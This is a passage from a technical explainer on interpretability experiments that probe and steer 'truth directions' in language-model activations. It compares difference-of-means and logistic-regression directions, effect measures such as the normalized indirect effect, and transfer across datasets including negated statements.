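$$\text{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

with and without the intervention. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this quantity by 0.05 on average in Llama-3.1-8B, and a direction meant to cover every kind lowered it by 0.07.

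These effects are very small. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 1.05, so if the two had started out equally likely, the correct one would go from 50% to about 51%. The effects were larger where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, and close to zero where it favored the wrong one. Ying and colleagues conclude that their interventions adjust the model's confidence but don't reliably flip its predictions. This doesn't contradict the founding result, because their model was choosing between answers to a question, not judging a finished statement, and they used a different kind of direction, at one layer.

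The choice between probabilities and log-probabilities matters even within a single experiment. Suppose TRUE and FALSE share all the probability, and an intervention raises log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) by 2. If this difference starts at −1, a mildly FALSE verdict, PD rises from −0.46 to +0.46. If it starts at −5, a firmly FALSE verdict, PD rises only from −0.99 to −0.91. The two effects are equal on the log scale, but the first contributes more than ten times as much to an NIE. An NIE therefore mostly reflects the statements whose verdicts are close enough to the boundary between TRUE and FALSE for the intervention to flip them.

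*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* addresses a different worry, that a push along some direction might raise or lower every possible answer. It compares how much the correct answer's token and a random token each respond to pushes in opposite directions, then divides the difference by a measure of the noise to get a normalized interaction effect (also abbreviated "NIE"). The paper also reports a "success rate", the share of model–dataset combinations with a statistically significant effect. With a success rate of 80%, the share of verdicts that flipped could still be much lower.

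| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized indirect effect | Movement of the average verdict, as a share of the gap between true and false | How many verdicts changed |
| Flip rate | Share of verdicts that changed | How far each verdict moved |
| Log-probability change | Change in the ratio between two answers | Whether any verdict changed |
| Normalized interaction effect | Response of the correct token compared with a random one | How many verdicts changed |

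Readers can work out most of what they need if a paper reports the flip rate and the PD before and after the intervention. They can't convert an NIE back into probabilities without the two starting averages.

### Strength, layer and position

Any of these measures can come out large or small for the same direction, depending on how hard the experimenter pushes and where.

Strengths are hard to compare across papers because they are measured in different units. Marks and Tegmark use the distance between the means as their unit. Adarsh and colleagues scale the direction to length 1 and then multiply it, and the best multipliers were 10 to 15 in Llama but mostly 40 to 50 in Qwen. Typical activations may differ in length between the two models, so these multipliers don't show that Qwen is three or four times as resistant. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) accounts for this by expressing the strength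 as a fraction of the activation's length.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that as a direction is added more strongly, the total swing in the answers levels off, after which a good direction and a mediocre one look the same. It therefore compares directions at equal strength, below the level where this happens. At high enough strengths, the model stops producing coherent text. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw this in a separate experiment on Gemma 2 2B, where they added a vector associated with California while the model wrote text. At a strength of 420, two of four outputs contained broken or repeated fragments of words. At 2,000, all four were repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

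An experiment that measures only one-word verdicts would not reveal if the model could no longer write a sentence, because P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) can still look normal. It's therefore worth having the model generate some ordinary text under the same intervention.

The effect depends on the layer where the direction is added. If the layer is too early, the model may not yet have combined the subject of the statement with the rest of it, and later layers can overwrite the change. By a layer that is too late, the model may already be moving the answer to the final token. Adarsh and colleagues got the best results at layers 12 to 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the direction at several layers makes the overall intervention stronger, as the single-layer experiment in LLaMA-13B showed, so interventions at seven layers and at one layer differ in strength even if θ is identical.

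The position of the intervention affects both the size of the result and what it means. Marks and Tegmark intervened at the end of the statement, several tokens before the model had to answer. Adarsh and colleagues took their activations from the last token of a prompt that had told the model whether to support or refute the claim. A direction from there may partly represent the answer the model is about to give. Ying and colleagues added their vector to a constant inside layer 15, which changes every token the model reads, including the question. An effect at the end of the statement is the most informative about whether the model represents truth, because later layers still have to turn the altered activation into a verdict.

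### Why the two interventions differ in size

In each LLaMA model, the difference-of-means direction worked better for turning true verdicts into false ones than the reverse. The NIEs were 0.97 for true-to-false and 0.85 for false-to-true in LLaMA-2-13B, 0.95 and 0.81 in the 70B model, and 1.41 and 0.95 in the original LLaMA-13B. Both NIE formulas divide by the same gap, so the asymmetry must come from how far the verdicts moved.

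In LLaMA-13B, the average could fall by at most 1.55 for true statements and rise by at most 1.45 for false ones. This difference could explain only a small part of the gap between 1.41 and 0.95.

The single-layer experiment in LLaMA-13B counts against the explanation that the push towards TRUE was just too weak, because Marks and Tegmark chose the best strength separately for each intervention. At these strengths, the false→true intervention brought false statements to +0.43, while the true→false intervention brought true statements to −0.79. The NIEs were 0.88 and 1.34 respectively, so the asymmetry remained almost as large.

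A more promising explanation is that any disturbance to the activations makes the model somewhat more likely to answer FALSE, whichever way the vector points. This would strengthen the true→false intervention and weaken the false→true one. If the disturbance and truth-related effects add up, the disturbance accounts for half the difference between the two NIEs, which is 0.23 in LLaMA-13B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-2-13B and 0.07 in the 70B model. The truth-related part is about 0.9 or more in all three. One could test this explanation by adding random vectors of the same length and checking whether the model answers FALSE more often.

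The same internal change shifts a model's verdict more when the model starts out undecided about a statement than when it starts out nearly certain. The intervention will therefore look stronger on whichever group of statements has more undecided verdicts at the start.

In an extreme case, adding the direction affects only one group of trials. *The Truth Was Never Gone* varied the strength of the added vector in both directions, on trials where the true answer was either 1 or 0. When the true answer was 1, the share of truthful answers rose steadily from 36.5% at one end of the range to 52.4% at the other. When it was 0, the model never answered truthfully at any strength, even when the added vector was longer than the activation. An average over all the trials would have looked like a modest general effect, which is a good reason to report false→true and true→false separately.

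## Difference of means against logistic regression

In most of Marks and Tegmark's experiments, adding the difference of means changed the model's verdicts more than adding the direction given by a linear classifier's weights, sometimes several times more. Most researchers would start looking for a truth direction by training such a classifier on true and false statements, and these classifiers are very accurate.

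### How each method picks a direction

Both methods use an activation $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ for each training statement, where $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the dataset's average activation, which lets them leave out the constant $b$.

The difference-of-means direction is $\Delta\mu = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. Within each class, every statement has the same influence on it, and there are no settings to choose.

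Logistic regression looks for the weight vector $w$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(w \cdot x_i) + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - \sigma(w \cdot x_i)) \,\big]$$

Logistic regression chooses $w$ to maximize the log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct labels. Statements that it already classifies correctly and confidently have almost no further effect on $w$, so the final direction depends mainly on the statements that are hardest to classify.

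The direction that logistic regression finds depends partly on how the researcher fits it. An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 entries, but the cities dataset has only 1,496 statements. With more dimensions than statements, there are nearly always infinitely many directions that classify the training data perfectly. If training continues, $w$ keeps growing, and its direction approaches the one that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Stopping early or penalising large weights gives a different direction.

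Marks and Tegmark also tested contrast-consistent search, with pairs of opposite statements from cities and neg_cities.

Li and colleagues had compared these three kinds of direction earlier in 2023, in their experiments with attention heads and TruthfulQA. Shifting activations in the direction from one mean to the other worked better for making the model truthful than shifting them along the classifier's weights. As they point out, a shift along the classifier's weights is equivalent to a step of gradient ascent on the classifier's output. No other shift of the same length raises the classifier's score as much. But the model's later layers compute something different from the classifier, so the shift that most raises the classifier's score needn't be the best one for making the model truthful.

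### The size of the gap

Marks and Tegmark carried the comparison over to verdicts on plain statements. These are the NIEs from an earlier version of their paper, again measured on Spanish translations:

| Training data | Method | LLaMA-13B, false→true | LLaMA-13B, true→false | LLaMA-2-13B, false→true | LLaMA-2-13B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
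| cities | Difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| cities and neg_cities | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| cities and neg_cities | Contrast-consistent search | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| cities and neg_cities | Difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The difference of means has the highest NIE in every column, for both sets of training data. Logistic regression does worst, below even contrast-consistent search, which doesn't use the labels.

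The published version covers LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B with four true/false training sets and both directions (false→true and true→false), which makes 16 comparisons. The difference of means had the highest NIE in 14 of them. The gap was sometimes very large in the 13B model. With cities as the training data, the false→true NIE was 0.77 for the difference of means and 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70B model, the gap was small or reversed. With the same training data, the true→false NIE was 0.89 for the difference of means and 0.99 for logistic regression.

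The result for the 70B model counts against the simple claim that logistic regression finds the wrong direction. The two directions may be closer together in the larger model, or both vectors may be strong enough to have nearly the maximum possible effect on true statements. An NIE doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The logistic-regression results also changed more between the two versions of the paper than the difference-of-means results did. For LLaMA-2-13B, with directions trained on cities and tested on false→true, the logistic-regression figure fell from 0.21 in the earlier version to 0.13 in the published one, while the difference-of-means figure stayed at 0.77. The logistic-regression direction may be sensitive to details of the fitting, though other changes to the experiment could also explain the drop.

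Some of the difference of means' advantage in NIE appears even when the training data has nothing to do with truth, so its higher NIE doesn't prove that it is closer to the model's representation of truth. In the earlier version, Marks and Tegmark also computed directions from their "likely" dataset, where the text ends in either a likely or an unlikely token. The difference of means reached NIEs between 0.59 and 0.68, while logistic regression reached at most 0.10.

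### Why a good classifier points elsewhere

Marks and Tegmark's geometric explanation requires only that the model represent truth along one direction and some other feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. It applies even when the training data isn't confounded. They note that such overlaps may be typical under the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In that case, the feature directions can't all be mutually perpendicular.

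Suppose the other feature is how familiar a city is, and that familiarity varies as much among true statements as among false ones. Since the familiarity direction overlaps with the truth direction, a statement about a familiar city will lie further along the truth direction than a statement about an obscure city with the same truth value. A classifier that measures only position along the truth direction will therefore make mistakes. It can make fewer by estimating familiarity from another part of the activation and subtracting its contribution. The resulting weight vector tilts away from the familiarity direction and no longer points along the truth direction.

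A small example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Activations have two coordinates, and the mean difference and the covariance within each class are

$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On average, true statements are 2 higher than false ones on the first coordinate and the same on the second. Among statements with the same label, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.9.

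A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has to separate two groups whose centres are 2 apart and whose standard deviations are 1. If the groups are normally distributed, it will be right about 84% of the time. Now take the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the second. The centres are still 2 apart, because the second coordinate has the same average in both groups. But the variance falls to

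$$1 - 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

so the standard deviation is only 0.44, and accuracy rises to about 99%.

The weights $(1, -0.9)$ are therefore much better for telling true from false. The weight on the second coordinate cancels noise in the first, and it doesn't mean that true and false statements differ on the second coordinate. But adding a vector proportional to $(1, -0.9)$ to an activation changes the second coordinate almost as much as the first.

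The general formula for the best weights in this setting is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. Multiplying by it gives more weight to directions in which statements of the same class vary little, and less to directions in which they vary a lot. The result points the same way as $\Delta\mu$ if the activations vary equally in all directions, or if $\Delta\mu$ happens to line up with one of the principal axes of the variation.

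Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction when the data are Gaussian. Put the average true activation at $m$ and the average false one at $-m$, so that $\Delta\mu = 2m$, and let both classes have covariance $\Sigma$. A quick way to see the result is to compare how probable an activation $x$ is under each class:

$$\log \frac{p(x \mid \text{true})}{p(x \mid \text{false})} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x+m) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-m) = 2\,m^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$$

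If true and false statements are equally common, the probability that $x$ comes from a true statement is $\sigma(2\,m^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$. Logistic regression fits a function of exactly this form, so with enough data its weight vector will be $2\,\Sigma^{-1} m$, which equals $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$.

Marks and Tegmark use a slightly different approach. They first whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. In the transformed space, the best classifier points from one mean to the other, and undoing the transformation introduces $\Sigma^{-1}$.

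To classify held-out statements from the training dataset, they use $\sigma(\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$, which is about as accurate as logistic regression. For other datasets and for interventions, they use $\Delta\mu$ without the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction.

The theorem describes an idealised case. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and the two classes may have different covariances. When there are fewer statements than dimensions, logistic regression also tends towards the widest-margin direction, which can differ from $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. But the theorem does show that, even with unlimited data and no confounding features, logistic regression can work perfectly and still return a poor vector to add to the activations.

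### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished between a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern, the way the signal shows up in the measurements. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder can give weight to a brain area that carries no relevant signal, only because it helps cancel correlated noise. A map of the weights would then highlight an area unrelated to the decision under study.

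Haufe and colleagues also found a way to convert one into the other, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies to brain scans. One multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of all the data, $a = \Sigma_X w$. In the example above, with equal numbers of true and false statements, the overall covariance includes the spread between the two means, which raises the variance of the first coordinate from 1 to 2. The conversion gives

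$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.19 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second coordinate drops out, and the result points along $\Delta\mu$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that the pattern is always $\Delta\mu$ when the filter, meaning the classifier's weights, is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$.

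An intervention changes the activations, so it seems natural to add the pattern, which describes how activations differ between true and false statements. This is a reason to expect the difference of means to work better than logistic regression, but not proof, because the later layers may respond to only part of that difference.

According to a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark discuss in an appendix, the difference of means $\Delta\mu$ is the one direction whose removal from the activations prevents any linear classifier from doing better than chance. In the example, deleting the first coordinate leaves only the second, which has the same average for true and false statements. If one instead removes the component along the classifier's weights, $(1, -0.9)$, a new classifier can still get about 69% right from what remains, so even the best direction for detecting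 truth doesn't contain all the linear information about it.

### The length of the added vector

Part of the gap in the NIEs may arise simply because the logistic-regression vector is shorter. Marks and Tegmark don't make this argument, but it follows from their scaling rule, which makes the added vector $\theta$ the projection of $\Delta\mu$ onto the classifier's weights $w$. The length of $\theta$ is therefore $\|\Delta\mu\| \cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $\Delta\mu$ and $w$. This makes $\theta$ the shortest vector that raises the classifier's score by the required amount.

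The shortfall is even larger along $\Delta\mu$, where $\theta$ moves the activation by only $\|\Delta\mu\| \cos^2\varphi$. One factor of $\cos\varphi$ comes from $\theta$ being shorter than $\Delta\mu$, and the other from its pointing in a different direction.

In the example, the rule multiplies the weights $(1, -0.9)$ by $2/1.81$, so the added vector is about $(1.10, -0.99)$. This vector moves the first coordinate only 55% as far as the difference of means would, but it raises the classifier's score by the same amount because the change in the second coordinate makes up the rest. Adding $\Delta\mu$ moves the average false statement onto the average true one, so its score on every linear probe matches that of the average true statement.

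Lengthening the classifier's vector would only partly fix this. Moving the first coordinate by the full 2 would require adding $(2, -1.8)$, which would leave the average false statement 1.8 below the average true one on the second coordinate. Because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together, the new activation would be four standard deviations from the average true statement along the axis where statements vary least. The later layers may never have processed a similar activation.

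To estimate how much of the measured gap this could explain, suppose that only movement along $\Delta\mu$ affects the verdict, and that the NIE is proportional to that movement. In LLaMA-2-13B with cities as training data, the false→true NIE for logistic regression was about 17% of that for the difference of means, which would require $\cos^2\varphi = 0.17$, or an angle of about 66°. If the two vectors had the same length, the ratio at that angle would be $\cos\varphi$, about 41%, and the NIE for logistic regression would be 0.32 instead of 0.13.

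An angle of this size is plausible. In three other models, Sadeghi and Becker found cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 between a good classifier's direction and the difference of means, or angles of roughly 63° to 76°. But the calculation is rough, because Marks and Tegmark add the vector at several layers and an NIE is not proportional to the size of the push, especially near its maximum. It shows only that the scaling rule could account for a sizeable part of the gap.

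Li and colleagues used a different rule that favours the difference of means in the same way. They multiplied each direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it, and then by a strength $\alpha$. Classifiers tend to choose directions in which activations vary little, so the same $\alpha$ gives their directions a shorter push, which would be 57% as long in the example. They searched for good values of $\alpha$, which would compensate for this if they did it separately for each direction.

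### Comparing directions at equal side effect

A fair comparison of two directions requires equally strong pushes along each. Pushes of the same length can differ in strength because a model can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Sadeghi and Becker therefore match the directions by their side effect on unrelated text. They measure how much each intervention changes the model's next-token predictions on 200 Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They then compare the directions at strengths that produce the same average change.

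They also test a whole range of directions, not just two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets how much the covariance affects the direction. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects strongly for correlated noise, as a classifier does, and when $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points nearly along $\Delta\mu$. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within a class, so that they can compare models whose activations differ greatly in size.

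For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA. They estimated the directions from the roughly 2,900 labelled answers to half of the questions. On the other half, they measured how well each direction separated true answers from false ones, and how much adding it favoured the true answer, measured as the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. They added the directions at a layer a little under halfway through each model.

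In all three models, the direction with $\lambda = \tau$ was the best classifier, or within a small margin of the best. It was much less effective than the difference of means at changing the answers in Llama and Qwen, and somewhat less effective in Gemma:

| Model | Probability that the best classifier ranks a true answer above a false one | Effect of adding the difference of means | Effect of the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, relative to the difference of means |
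|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 0.968 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

An effect of 0.33 multiplies the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by about 1.4, and an effect of 0.60 by about 1.8. In Llama, the classifier's direction has an effect of only about 0.07, which multiplies the ratio by 1.07. These shifts are modest because Sadeghi and Becker kept the side effect small. When they varied the allowed side effect from a quarter of that level to four times that level, the classifier's direction still had only 13–27% of the effect of the difference of means in Llama and Qwen, and 61–72% in Gemma.

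Shorter vectors can't account for these results, because at equal side effect the vectors added along the directions at the classifier end were 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the one along the difference of means, and they still had less effect on truthfulness. Most of this gap is due to the angle between those directions and the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the effect of each direction by assuming that only its component along $\Delta\mu$ matters. For the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, they predicted 0.38 of the effect of the difference of means in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, and measured 0.21 and 0.25. In Gemma they predicted 0.33 but measured 0.64, so the rest of the vector must have had an effect there too.

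Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for truthfulness and for whether a Yelp review is positive or negative. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the directions that changed the model's behaviour most were closer to the difference of means than the directions that classified best, although the two ranges overlapped slightly in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer in Llama, where adding the difference of means didn't help at all.

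The difference of means won fewer than 59 times, because the best choice was often somewhere between the two ends. For truthfulness at the main layer, no direction beat the difference of means by more than 10%. At layer 20 of Qwen, an intermediate direction had 2.4 times its effect, but the difference of means had an effect of only 0.12 there, so the ratio overstates the improvement. For reviews, intermediate directions gave gains of 27–56% at the main layer.

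Some of these details depend on the prompts. In the main experiment, the text used for the intervention included an instruction that was missing from the text used to estimate the directions. Sadeghi and Becker also ran a version in which the two matched. The gain for reviews disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 0.29 times the effect of the difference of means in Llama and 0.19 times in Qwen, much as before. In Gemma it had 1.30 times the effect, because without the instruction the effect of the difference of means fell from 0.56 to 0.19, while that of the classifier's direction fell only from about 0.36 to 0.25. The best directions for changing answers were still closer to the difference of means than the best classifiers were, but in Gemma a classifier-like direction clearly beat the difference of means itself.

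The experiment doesn't settle what happens with TRUE and FALSE verdicts. It measures the relative likelihood of written answers to questions designed around misconceptions, which can change without changing the answer the model gives. The directions also come from the same benchmark that Sadeghi and Becker used to test them, whereas Marks and Tegmark trained on statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish words. And the experiment's classifiers are computed from a formula rather than trained by logistic regression. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the vector's length alone explains the advantage Marks and Tegmark found.

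### Regularization and directions with little variance

Emneby and colleagues saw a more extreme failure in their birth-year swaps. The least-squares direction had no effect, but the direction from ridge regression, which penalises large weights, did have an effect.

Their explanation considers the activations one principal component at a time. Principal components are perpendicular axes chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated, which means that one can work out each weight separately:

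$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the covariance between the component and the birth year, $\sigma^2$ is the component's variance, $n$ is the number of prompts and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives least squares.

Suppose one component has a variance of 10 and a covariance with birth year of 1, while another has a variance of 0.001 and a covariance of 0.001. The second component's correlation with birth year is only a tenth as strong, but least squares gives it a weight of 1, ten times the first component's 0.1. With the penalty that worked best in Llama-2-7B, which corresponds to $\lambda/n = 1.25$, the weights of the first and second components become about 0.09 and 0.0008.

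Small covariances of this kind arise by chance in any finite sample. In Llama-2-7B, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 components. Among these, components with low variance can still dominate the least-squares direction. Emneby and colleagues trained another direction specifically to change the model's answers. The least-squares direction was almost perpendicular to it, at 85°. The ridge direction was 26° from it, even though they had used interventions only to choose the strength of the ridge penalty.

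Testing on new data would have exposed the problem here. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. But such a test doesn't always expose the problem. They ran a parallel experiment on a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a simple random process, for which they could calculate the correct output exactly. There, the least-squares probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but interventions based on it had almost no effect.

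Vector length also makes these results harder to interpret. In the small transformer, the intervention made the smallest change needed to bring the probe's output to the desired value, which is Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule in another form. A probe with huge weights needs only a tiny change. In Llama-2-7B, the swaps copied values from real prompts, and since activations hardly vary along the least-squares direction, the typical swap along it was about 14 times smaller than along the ridge direction. The finding of no effect therefore applies only within the range that real activations cover. A much larger change might have had an effect, but it would also have produced activations that never occur naturally.

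Emneby and colleagues studied numbers rather than true and false statements, and they say their theory doesn't cover logistic regression. Their work is still closely connected to the difference of means through ridge regression. As the ridge penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the label. For a true/false label, these covariances are proportional to $\Delta\mu$, so ridge regression with a very strong penalty gives the same direction as the difference of means. In Llama-2-7B, strengthening the penalty improved interventions on birth years only up to a point, after which they got worse.

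The same limit exists for logistic regression on a balanced dataset. With a strong enough penalty, $w$ stays close to zero and the classifier's output stays close to 0.5 for every statement. All the statements then have the same influence on the fit, and the weights again point along $\Delta\mu$. Depending on the penalty, "logistic regression" can therefore mean anything from the widest-margin direction to the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark's figures compare the difference of means with only one such fit. Measuring how much better the difference of means is at flipping verdicts would require repeating their experiment on the curated statements with a range of penalties and comparing the directions when their side effects are equal.

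## Whether a direction learned on one dataset flips verdicts on another

A truth direction estimated on one dataset can transfer to another in two ways. It can classify the new statements, with true ones lying further along it than false ones, and it can flip the model's verdicts on them when a researcher adds it to the activations. Much of the research on how general truth directions are has measured only classification, which takes far less compute. Researchers can save the activations once and test any number of directions on them, whereas every intervention needs new runs of the model.

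A direction that classifies statements well on a new dataset may not be good at flipping the model's verdicts there. Once the activations are centred, a linear probe's answer depends only on the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, so it isn't affected by doubling the length of $\theta$ or by the layers after the probe. The effect of an intervention depends on both that length and those later layers. On a dataset of Spanish translations, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions from all their fitting methods classified statements about equally well, but the difference-of-means direction usually moved the verdicts much further.

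### From cities and numbers to Spanish words

These are their NIEs for difference-of-means directions from four training sets, all tested on the Spanish translations in sp_en_trans:

| Training data | LLaMA-2-13B, false→true | LLaMA-2-13B, true→false | LLaMA-2-70B, false→true | LLaMA-2-70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and neg_cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
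| larger_than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The larger_than row is the most striking evidence of transfer. The false statements "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" have almost nothing else in common, since judging the first requires comparing quantities and judging the second requires knowing a word. Yet a vector derived from number comparisons alone moved the average verdict on false translations 71% of the way to the average verdict on true ones in the 13B model, and 67% of the way in the 70B model.

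The evidence is limited because every figure, across four training sets and two models, comes from the same 354 test statements. Marks and Tegmark didn't try to flip verdicts about cities with a vector from Spanish words, or verdicts on negated translations with any vector. One test dataset may not be representative, because *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found that the effects of its interventions varied between combinations of probe, model and dataset, even with their strength calibrated.

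Adding opposite statements to the training data raised all four NIEs for cities. For number comparisons, it cut both NIEs sharply in the 13B model and hardly changed them in the 70B model.

### Why negation matters

Training on both statements and their negations can cancel a feature other than truth, such as how closely a city and a country are associated. This association correlates positively with truth in cities and negatively in neg_cities, so the difference of means is truth plus association on cities and truth minus association on neg_cities. Averaging the two differences cancels the association.

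Marks and Tegmark saw signs of a feature that correlates with truth in both the cities and neg_cities datasets when they plotted activations from LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements in the two datasets separate in opposite directions. These directions are roughly perpendicular a few layers later and aligned in later layers. One interpretation they offer is that the model first computes something like association and later computes the more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both datasets.

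Adding neg_cities to the training data also improved classification on other datasets, mostly on negated Spanish translations. The NIEs in the table are for affirmative Spanish translations, so the gains in classification and in flipping verdicts came largely from different test statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, expressed the idea as a model with two directions. They approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ by

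$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's mean activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Moving along the polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, leads towards the true statements in an affirmative dataset but towards the false ones in a negated dataset. Bürger and colleagues choose the two vectors that minimise the squared distance between the approximations and the real activations.

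When the data are balanced, the solution takes one line. Write $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_N$ for the differences of means on affirmative and negated statements. The model implies that $\Delta_A = 2(t_G + t_P)$ and $\Delta_N = 2(t_G - t_P)$, so

$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{4}(\Delta_A + \Delta_N) \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{4}(\Delta_A - \Delta_N)$$

The general direction therefore points the same way as the difference between the means of true and false statements, taken over affirmative and negated statements together. Marks and Tegmark's vector from cities and neg_cities is an estimate of $2t_G$ from one topic, whereas Bürger and colleagues used six topics.

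They tested both directions as classifiers, mainly at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, on topics left out of the training data. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For $t_G$ it was close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. For $t_P$ it was close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones, so $t_P$ ranks negated statements almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, which explains why such probes fail on negated statements. They found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2-13B models.

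Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics. A direction learned from a single dataset can therefore contain a third component that is specific to its topic and shouldn't help on others.

They didn't add either direction while the model was running, and they name this as future work. Their formula does make a prediction about what would happen. The average false negated statement sits at $\mu - t_G + t_P$, and the average true one at $\mu + t_G - t_P$. Adding the vector from affirmative statements, $2t_G + 2t_P$, takes the false one to

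$$\mu + t_G + 3t_P$$

This point has the correct $t_G$ component but is $4t_P$ away from the target. If the later layers use only $t_G$, the verdict should flip as easily as for an affirmative statement. If they also use $t_P$, the flip should be weaker or fail. Adding the cities vector to statements in neg_sp_en_trans would test this directly.

The existing NIEs suggest that the two language models don't depend much on $t_P$ when they give a verdict. Under the two-direction account, the vector from affirmative statements moves the average false affirmative statement exactly onto the average true one, while $2t_G$ stops short by $2t_P$. If the later layers relied on $t_P$, the vector from cities alone should therefore work better on affirmative Spanish translations than the vector from cities and neg_cities. It worked worse in both models and for both interventions. The differences are modest,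 between 0.06 and 0.23, and parts of the vectors specific to cities could have contributed to them.

### The larger_than anomaly

For number comparisons, the opposite statements come from smaller_than. In LLaMA-2-13B, including them cuts the NIEs from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. The reduced NIEs add up to 0.79, and any sum below 1 means that the interventions didn't erase the original gap. On average, true statements still leaned further towards TRUE after the subtraction than false statements did after the addition.

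Classification went the other way. Probes trained on both number datasets classified Spanish translations more accurately than probes trained on larger_than alone, and they were more than 95% accurate whichever method Marks and Tegmark used to fit them. They call the combination surprising and say that there is more to understand about how training on opposites affects truth probes. (They also ask why the vector from cities and neg_cities did poorly in the 70B model while the one from both number datasets did well. The table shows no such contrast, with NIEs of 0.81 and 0.95 for cities and 0.66 and 1.03 for numbers.)

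Another of their observations helps narrow down the anomaly, although they don't connect the two. In the 13B model, true and false statements in larger_than separate in the opposite direction from those in smaller_than. In the 70B model, both datasets separate along a common direction, and the NIEs hardly change.

The two datasets are the same size and each is half true, so the combined difference of means is the average of the two separate ones. Components that point in opposite directions cancel, which makes the combined vector shorter. The shorter vector may still flip verdicts, because averaging doesn't shorten the part that the two datasets share. If only that part affected the verdicts on Spanish words, and both datasets had the same amount of it, the NIE would stay the same.

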